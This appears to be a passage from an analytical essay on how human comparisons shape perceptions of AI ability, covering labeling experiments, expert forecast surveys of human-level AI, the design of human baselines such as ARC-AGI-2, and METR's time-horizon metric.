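*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) used a label closer to the claims that AI companies make. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some nothing about the author. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI model as "expert" because developers were advertising their models with phrases such as "graduate level expert reasoning".

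Reading the message raised support for the policy by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Support differed by 0.1 points between the "expert AI" label and no label, and by about 1 point between the AI and human expert labels. Neither difference was significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it. About nine in ten people believed what they read about the author, so they had not ignored the labels. Only older participants responded noticeably to the labels, and for them the AI label was about 3 points less persuasive than the human one.

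But no group was told that the author was simply "an AI model". If the word "expert" made the message more persuasive and "AI" made it less so, the two effects could have cancelled out. We therefore can't determine the effect of "expert" from this experiment.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of Mitchell's worry. The researchers edited published articles on language models and on recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products, into two versions with the same content. Where one version states that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other states that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages.

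Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read one of these versions. Hou and colleagues compared the two wordings on 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether humans may lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and so can provide evidence that an effect is small or absent. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

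The remaining 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of its effect on society became clearly more negative. So a single reading session can change opinions about AI. These readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions on testing changed after the reading, and Hou and colleagues compared them only with their own earlier answers.

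### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked. Khadpe and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to use an assistant, and Chen and colleagues asked what kind of mind a language model has. Gallegos and colleagues asked about public policy, and a reader can think an expert AI model is brilliant but still judge its argument about student athletes on the merits. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, but none was a rating of how able today's systems are. The closest were questions about whether AI will match doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. The question about teachers gave the only sign of an effect, which was weak and appeared among people who had read about language models. With 13 outcomes, it could easily be chance.

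The second study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence that beliefs can change without much change in behaviour, because it measured both. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after seeing a response from an invented language model called Theta. They chose the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the figure for each video group was between 74 and 77 per cent. The companion video changed what people thought a language model was, but those who watched it relied on Theta no more than the other groups did.

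The one exception was in the half of Theta's responses that the researchers had made self-contradictory. One, for instance, stated that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. Agreement with these responses fell to 62 per cent overall and to 57 per cent among people who had seen the machine video. Thinking of the model as a machine may have made them a little more alert.

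The experiments also differed in what they varied. Only Khadpe and colleagues compared an AI with people at clearly different levels of ability, as the labels "high-schooler" and "PhD" do. The words "companion" and "friend" do not specify a level of ability. The edited articles changed verbs and nouns without stating how good the systems were, so a null result for "think" is weak evidence about the effect of "PhD-level".

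Sample size explains less, though it does affect how much confidence each result deserves. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group. With 20 people per label, the second study by Khadpe and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of one word. Small studies that do find something tend to exaggerate it. Hou and colleagues had about 360 people for each wording, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2. If their wording had an immediate effect anywhere near the size of the toddler's, they would almost certainly have seen it.

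### From one success to the next

A comparison with a human may also affect beliefs by suggesting what else the machine can do. Hassabis's objection to "PhD-level" depended on this, since people assume that a physicist can count. Nicholas Epley and colleagues explained such assumptions in 2007 by saying that what we know about humans, or about ourselves, is a "readily accessible base for induction" about anything unfamiliar. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* quoted this passage in 2024.

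Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, on subjects from mathematics to law.

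For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change what people expected of it on the other. When it did, the change was regular enough for a computer program to predict from the text of the questions. For example, Vafa and colleagues suggest that someone who sees a model answer a college physics question may expect it to manage elementary mathematics too, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. They liken this to the way people judge one another's expertise. The comparison is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because participants didn't judge any humans.

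These inferences matter because people decide which tasks to give a model. Its performance in use is

performance = Σ h(x) × t(x)

where h(x) is the share of the work that consists of question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model can do worse in use if it gives people the wrong idea of its limits. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler calculus with one variable. Suppose that the user of the first model notices its limits and gives it nothing but arithmetic. All its answers are right. The user of the second sees it solve a hard calculus problem, assumes that it can do the easier kind, and gives it equal amounts of all three. Now a third of the answers are wrong, although the second model can do everything the first can and more.

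Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models. They used the collected judgements to work out which questions people would entrust to each model. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident after seeing a few good answers.

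In experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people treated an AI's failure at something humans find easy as strong evidence that it was bad in general, and its success at something humans find hard as strong evidence that it was good. Such inferences are often right about a person, but they can lead people to badly underestimate or overestimate a machine with uneven abilities. People who dismissed a whole model because it miscounted the letters in "strawberry" made the first inference, and Musk publicly made the second when he treated solving the Riemann hypothesis as proof of superintelligence.

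Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. Some of its unhelpful answers were close to what a person might have said by mistake, while others missed the question in a way that few people would. Users could learn equally little about the chatbot's quality from either kind, but they lost more trust in it after the less human answers. Making a chatbot seem human may therefore encourage users to judge its mistakes by human standards.

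People expect human-like choices from AI as well as human-like abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in various decision problems when acting for a human user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. Nobody had told the participants that the model was like a person, so they seem to have started from that assumption. This may be one reason why adding a few human words to an article makes so little difference.

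### The comparisons people choose themselves

Outside experiments, people invent their own reference points. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". The researchers sorted the answers into 20 common types, including a tool, a brain, a teacher, a friend, a thief and a god.

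To measure how human each comparison was, they had a language model estimate which pronoun fits it best:

A = log(P(he or she) / P(it))

If the model gives "he or she" a probability of 60 per cent and "it" 20 per cent in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher", the ratio is 3 and the score is above zero. "AI is a library" would score below zero. By this measure, people's comparisons became 34 per cent more human-like over the period. A measure of warmth rose by 41 per cent.

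The comparisons, together with their human-likeness, warmth and competence, accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18 per cent of the variation in how willing they were to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. The survey can't show that the comparison caused the lower trust. The reverse seems more likely here, since people who already distrust AI have reason to call it a thief.

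Other surveys ask people to compare AI with themselves. In early 2025 Elon University asked American users of language models whether the models were smarter than they were. About half said yes, and about a quarter said "a lot smarter". The answer depends on people's opinion of themselves as well as their opinion of AI. Patrick Heck and colleagues reported in 2018 that 65 per cent of Americans considered themselves more intelligent than average. A modest person and a confident one could agree on what a model can do and still answer differently. The question also assumes that a single scale can measure both human and model intelligence. A nurse who knows that the model writes better English than she does but couldn't calm a patient has to decide which of these counts as "smart".

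### Testing the chart and "PhD-level"

None of these experiments showed participants the line from village idiot to Einstein or the phrase "PhD-level". The comparisons to a toddler and a professional come closest to the school ladder, and the phrase "expert AI model" comes closest to the claims made for GPT-5. But the researchers didn't ask in either case which tasks people expected the system to manage.

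An experiment on the chart could give everyone the same description of a model, with examples of what it does well and badly. One group would see the everyday scale, another Yudkowsky's, and a third no scale at all. Range-frequency theory predicts that the second group will rate the model lowest. More importantly, participants would also estimate things like how likely the model is to draft a sound contract, or how soon a successor will make a discovery in physics. If the chart changed these estimates as well as the ratings, it would have changed what people expect to happen, and not just how they use a scale. By the formula above, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people per group, or 1,200 in all.

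Researchers could test the "PhD-level" label by showing it to one group and showing another only the result behind it, for example that the model answered 88 per cent of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly. Both groups would then estimate how likely the model is to succeed at tasks the test doesn't cover, such as noticing a faulty experiment or counting the letters in a word. Higher estimates in the first group would mean that the label leads people to expect abilities they have seen no evidence for. Comparing the estimates with the model's actual performance would also show whether the label made people more or less accurate.

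A single-session experiment still couldn't measure the effect of hearing "PhD-level" every week for a year. Repetition might strengthen a small effect, but people also learn from using the systems. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, viewers of the companion video rated a model's cognitive capacities at an average of 5.83 out of 7 if they did so immediately, and 5.41 if they first answered the eight questions with Theta's unreliable help.

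## Does the choice of human reference point change expert forecasts?

Forecasters need to know which people machines must match, and at what work, before they can predict when machines will reach "human level". Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about two human-level milestones, one covering every task that human workers do and the other every occupation. In its 2023 survey, the researchers expected machines to be capable of every task by about 2047, but of every occupation only by about 2116.

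*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, 15 per cent of those contacted. Questions were assigned at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. 1,714 people forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 forecast "full automation of labor". Full automation requires every occupation to be automatable, and an occupation is automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions came with instructions to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

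Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average probability reached 50 per cent.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers and still shows a gap of 56 years. The 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, had 352 respondents and already showed the same pattern:

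| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years | Ratio of the waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The last column shows the wait for all occupations divided by the wait for all tasks, with both counted from the year of the survey. Since 2022, the number of years between the two dates has shrunk, but the ratio of the waits has grown slightly.

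### Why the two dates should be close

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks of a surgeon, a plumber and a judge's clerk. Every occupation should then be automatable as well. So for any year y,

P(every occupation by y) ≥ P(every task by y)

The survey's averages show the opposite. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the average probability passes 50 per cent for tasks by 2047 but reaches only 20 per cent for occupations in 2051. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, with hundreds in each group, so chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 69 years.

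The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting or averaging. Half the respondents gave the years in which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years. Adamczewski reports the median answers:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
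| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

A question about "every task" seems to include deciding which patient to see next, since that is something doctors do. One could object that an occupation is more than a list of tasks, because a doctor also has to make that decision and take responsibility if it goes wrong. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

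*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as an effect of framing but misquotes the question. It describes the tasks milestone as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording, from an older survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, sets a much lower standard. A reader would expect machines to match a typical person in most professions long before they beat workers in all of them, and so wouldn't see why the result is puzzling.

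### What else differed between the two questions

The random draw rules out the explanation that the people who forecast occupations were more cautious. It doesn't show which part of the question made the difference, because the two sets of questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation".

People asked about occupations first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). After that, they gave a date for all occupations. Someone who has just thought of a research mathematician has a difficult case in mind, while someone asked about "every task" may be thinking of ordinary office work. The two groups may therefore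 have compared machines with different people, even though both questions refer to "human workers".

Only the tasks question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers who expected a war or a long ban on AI research therefore had a reason to give later dates on the occupations question. But this would explain most of the gap only if they expected a great deal of disruption.

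Others may have misread the question. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or may give the date by which they expect employers to have actually replaced everyone. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, similarly guesses that respondents expect humans to keep machines out of at least one job. Respondents were told to ignore this, but some may have overlooked the instruction.

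Adamczewski's analysis gives some support to the idea that people understood the occupations question in different ways. For the years 2080 and 2100, one large group put the chance of full automation near zero and another near 100 per cent. The answers about tasks had no such split. The 2116 date therefore reflects an average between two camps more than a typical researcher's opinion.

AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning respondents to four groups. Two groups would forecast when AI could do all tasks and two when it could do all occupations, and one group in each pair would first answer the questions about particular jobs. All four would get the same assumption about science. If the gap between task and occupation forecasts disappeared among respondents who hadn't first considered particular jobs, those questions would explain the gap better than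 the word "occupation" does.

### When only the format changes

The two answer formats are a cleaner experiment because the milestone is the same in both. In 2023, researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities forecast a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years forecast the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

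The effect is just as clear for a single job, retail salesperson. Adamczewski found that about 85 per cent of respondents asked for the year by which automation had an even chance named 2043 or earlier. Yet when others were asked for the probability of automation by 2043, their median answer was only 50 per cent.

Anchoring could be part of the reason, since one format gives people years and the other gives them probabilities. But the formats also ask for different kinds of answer, so the survey can't show how much is due to anchoring. A direct test would keep the format and change only the numbers, for example by asking one group about 10, 20 and 40 years and another about 20, 50 and 100.

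Changing the question format doubled the forecast wait for machines that can do every task. The forecast wait for machines that can do every occupation was almost four times as long as the wait for every task. Format can't explain this second difference, because AI Impacts used both formats for both milestones. But the effect of format does show that researchers can give very different dates for the same event.

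The format of a question can greatly change the answers of people who aren't AI researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risks from AI in different ways. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million, and estimates were much lower when people saw the odds of some unlikely events as examples. Grace and colleagues note that experts used to working with numbers may be less easily swayed.

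Readers can also misunderstand the answer if they don't know the exact question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, runs a regular survey of AI experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and changed the wording after criticism. The two can be very different. An expert who is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will say "rapid" sees no chance that most of the panel will.

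### Other definitions, other forecasters

Other surveys use different reference points and arrive at different dates:

| Forecasters | What machines must do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| The same survey | every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
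| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | the same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | pass the tests for a "weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | pass the tests for the "first general" AI | 2032 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The standard in the LEAP question uses the same percentile as the "Expert" level in Google DeepMind's scheme. Both LEAP dates also have a condition attached. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance without the condition is

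0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent

The date with a true 50 per cent chance would therefore be later than 2050. This is a rough calculation, because it combines the medians of two different questions.

Metaculus defines each of its two milestones by a set of tests. A "weakly general" system must pass for human in a typed conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game in under 100 hours of play. The "first general" system must also convince judges that it is human while they spend two hours trying to expose it, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on fixed sets of programming and knowledge questions. These tests combine several reference points, and some of the required scores don't refer to people. None of the tests requires a machine to do a job more cheaply than a worker. A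 machine could pass them all in 2032 and still be unable to replace a nurse, so a 2032 forecast for passing the tests doesn't contradict a 2098 forecast for replacing workers.

The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates probably reflects a harder milestone, because the forecasters come from the same site. A small recent poll also asked the same researchers about two milestones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes the poll, which the publication Cybernews conducted among 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3 per cent (about 23 people) thought that a system already existed that could match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Only 5.9 per cent (about 6 people) thought that one existed that was considerably better than the best experts.

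But when forecasts come from different surveys, the harder milestone doesn't always get the later date. The LEAP milestone leaves out physical work and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people, so it should be easier to reach than machines doing every task, although its 90th-percentile standard is demanding. Yet the LEAP experts gave it a later date than AI researchers had given for every task in a survey more than a year earlier.

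In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do over 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they gave this an even chance of happening by 2060. AI Impacts got almost exactly the same date in 2016 and 2022 for the much harder standard of every task. Either differences between the groups surveyed happened to cancel the effect of the easier standard, or researchers paid little attention to the details of the definition.

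Different groups' median forecasts can be nine years apart even when the human reference point is as exact as a number of working hours. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and the public when a model would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The scale comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The groups agreed much more closely about the end of 2026, when they expected models to manage tasks of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively.

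Müller and Bostrom found a similar difference when they put the same question to four groups in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a median answer of 2040 among people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, 2050 among a group of the most-cited AI researchers, and 2040 for all respondents combined. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents came from that conference and only 29 from the most-cited group. With a larger share from the most-cited group, the same answers could have produced a later overall median.

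*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, shows a larger difference between groups. Among Anthropic's own staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. But "your current work" is a very different reference point for a programmer at Anthropic than for a roofer.

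### Which date gets reported

Articles that report the AI Impacts dates usually give only the earlier one, for tasks, although the researchers who gave the later one, for occupations, came from the same random draw. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations.

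Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to both questions, with equal weight, into a single forecast. His preferred method gives a 20 per cent chance of automating "all tasks or occupations" by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He argues that people will remember only one headline result, and that AI Impacts already combines the two answer formats. That comparison is only partly fair, because the two formats ask about the same event, while nobody has shown that researchers understood the two milestones as the same event. A single date is convenient, but it doesn't show readers that the forecast moved by decades when the question changed from tasks to occupations.

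## What makes a human reference point appropriate?

Checking a claim of "human level" requires knowing which people took part in the comparison and what they did. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers on language model benchmarks, found a human baseline (measured results from people on the same task) in 146 papers and none in 305. Existing baselines are often poor. Romero and colleagues list the faults documented in *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (2025), a review by Kevin Wei and colleagues: small or convenient samples, different test questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

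### What a baseline has to specify

A comparison needs a named task, because a machine's ability at one task is a poor guide to its ability at another. Altman did not name one in his remark about scientists.

A reference point also needs a clear description of the people being compared with the AI. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam fell from about the 90th to the 48th when only the comparison group changed. Researchers disagree about which group to use for claims about humans in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's framework of ten abilities, limits its sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually get from school. Romero and colleagues use the world's whole population. They point out that this includes babies and old people whose minds are declining,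 which makes "human level" easier to reach.

The choice of reference group can determine whether a machine counts as better than humans. Suppose adults who finished secondary school solve 80 per cent of a set of problems on average, other adults solve 30 per cent, and the two groups are equally large. The average adult then solves 55 per cent, so a machine that solves 65 per cent is better than the average adult but worse than the average adult who finished secondary school.

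Small groups give unreliable averages. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 20 people is uncertain by about 7 points either way, and the average of 400 people by about 1.5. People who are paid the same whatever they answer may not try very hard, so a machine could beat them without being better than people who care about the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

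An average alone is still not enough. Two groups may both average 70 per cent on a test even though their scores are spread differently. In the first, everyone scores between 65 and 75, while in the second, half score 50 and half score 90. A machine that scores 80 per cent beats everyone in the first group but only half of the second. Burnell and colleagues therefore want to report what share of the sample a system outperforms, separately for each of the ten abilities. Keeping the abilities separate also avoids the need to choose weights for a single total. For the top of the range, they prefer the 99th percentile to the best individual score, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

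People and machines should also answer the same questions. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on psychology experiments, took most of its human results from earlier studies. In one of its picture-memory tests, the new pictures are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would probably score higher than the published figure. A machine that matches that figure would then look more human than it is. The benchmark's makers acknowledge this and plan to test people on all ten tasks.

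Burnell and colleagues also ask that humans and AI systems get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. This is difficult because many AI systems have a built-in calculator or web browser. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its tools, although they admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Testing with or without tools is acceptable, but a physicist without a computer and a model with one are not doing the same task. Readers need to know the time limit, tools and number of attempts for both the humans and the AI.

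The machine's score is uncertain no matter how many people are tested. Burnell and colleagues mention badly written prompts, tests that don't isolate the ability they are meant to measure, and chance, since the same model can give very different results when it repeats a task. If a model scores 72 on one run and 64 on the next, that isn't enough evidence that it has passed a human average of 70.

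Finally, the comparison has to suit the decision that depends on it. An employer choosing between a person and a machine cares about cost as well as ability. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one way to include cost, the "expenditure horizon". METR compares how much a human and an AI agent have to spend to get the same improvement, and looks for the budget at which they do equally well. The human is the better buy only above that budget.

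METR estimated the expenditure horizons of six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1 per cent gain in speed took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, but a manager with a $1,000 budget could still find it more useful than being told that an agent is "as good as a junior researcher".

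Some decisions need no human comparison. If a clinic can tolerate at most one wrong dose in 100,000, it needs to know the machine's error rate. A machine could make fewer errors than the average nurse and still exceed that limit. "STREAM (ChemBio)" allows developers to leave out the human baseline if they explain why it would be inappropriate or impractical.

### Two human levels on ARC-AGI-2

One set of human results can support very different "human levels". In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people in a conference room. Each person got $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. In an average session, people solved 16 of 26 test grids, so the bonus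 was probably around $60, which gave them a real reason to try.

People solved 62 per cent of the grids they attempted. Looking at a grid for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so the figure includes people who gave up almost at once. Chollet and colleagues then kept only puzzles that two or more people had at least partly solved within their first two tries. After further checks, the final benchmark contained only puzzles that at least two people had solved.

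For the same group of people, "human level" could therefore mean roughly 60 per cent, the success rate of an ordinary attempt, or 100 per cent, the share of puzzles that at least one of them could solve. A model that solves 80 per cent would be well above the first figure and well below the second.

Even the average depends on how one calculates it. For the selected puzzles, Chollet and colleagues give a success rate of 66 per cent if they pool all the attempts, but 75 per cent if they average the rates for each puzzle. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try another and five solve it. The success rates of 100 and 50 per cent average 75 per cent, but only 7 of the 12 attempts succeeded, or 58 per cent.

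The 100 per cent owes a lot to the selection rule. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle. If one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62 per cent

A puzzle that only one person in five can solve would thus pass more often than not, and with a hundred people it would almost certainly pass. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the original version of the benchmark, acknowledges the same effect. About ten people tried each task, and 98.8 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The study predicts that this share would rise with a thousand people.

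A group of people can score 100 per cent between them without any one person doing so. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original benchmark and together solved every task. Pooling also raises machine scores. In a 2020 contest on that benchmark, the best program solved 20 per cent of the hidden tasks, but all the programs together solved 49 per cent. It would be unfair to measure the gap between machines and humans by comparing one model with the combined successes of a group of people.

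The 100 per cent figure is still useful for showing that the puzzles are fair. We would learn little from a machine's failure on a puzzle that nobody could solve, and Chollet and colleagues wanted puzzles that people without special training can do. But someone who claims that a model reasons as well as an ordinary person should compare it with the average human score or, better, the distribution of individual scores.

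The next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also measures efficiency. It recorded 486 members of the public playing small interactive games and used the median human as a reference. Its efficiency data come only from 1,614 completed levels, so an attempt that a player abandoned affects the success rate but not the efficiency figures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon uses human working time as the reference point instead of a human score. METR's original method used 170 tasks (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). The shortest take people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing trades takes about eight hours.

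METR first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives very slow workers less influence than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the result is two hours instead of two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

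Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR counted each run as a success or a failure. On longer tasks, success typically meant reaching the score that the human workers had aimed for.

The third step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100 per cent for short tasks to near zero for long ones. The chance of success is

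p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer program looks for the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 whatever β is, so p is 1/2. The horizon can therefore be read straight off the curve at the point where it crosses 50 per cent.

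OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent success are roughly five times shorter, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With these values the curve gives

| Length of task for a human | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 88% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 7 hours 20 minutes | 23% |

So o3 would fail about one time in eight at a task that takes a human 11 minutes, and would sometimes complete one that takes a human a full workday. The 110 minutes also measure how long a human takes, and the model may need much more or much less time.

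Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent success rate gives no information about reliability, and many jobs do require a much higher rate. If the curve above held at the extremes, o3's horizon at 99 per cent success would be about half a minute. Kwa and colleagues say they can't measure horizons at such high success rates with confidence, because a few faulty tasks or unlucky runs would change the result. Fifty per cent is a sensible choice for comparing models because the data determine the curve best there, but someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised needs the horizon at a higher rate.

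### Recent values and their limits

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months up to 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's later estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By May, METR's chart showed about 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

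The 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and that METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Suppose a suite has only five 16-hour tasks and a model completes four. With β at 0.86, a model with a 30-hour horizon would get this result 29 per cent of the time and one with a 300-hour horizon would get it 27 per cent of the time, so the five tasks can hardly distinguish the two models.

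METR responded with an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some other abilities continued to grow exponentially.

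Timing people on longer tasks is very expensive. If ten people each spent a working month (about 167 hours) on the same task, they would need 1,670 hours, two-thirds of the time that METR recorded for its whole 2025 study. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $250,000. METR will therefore probably rely more on estimates as models improve, which would make the scale least certain in the range where people most want to use it.

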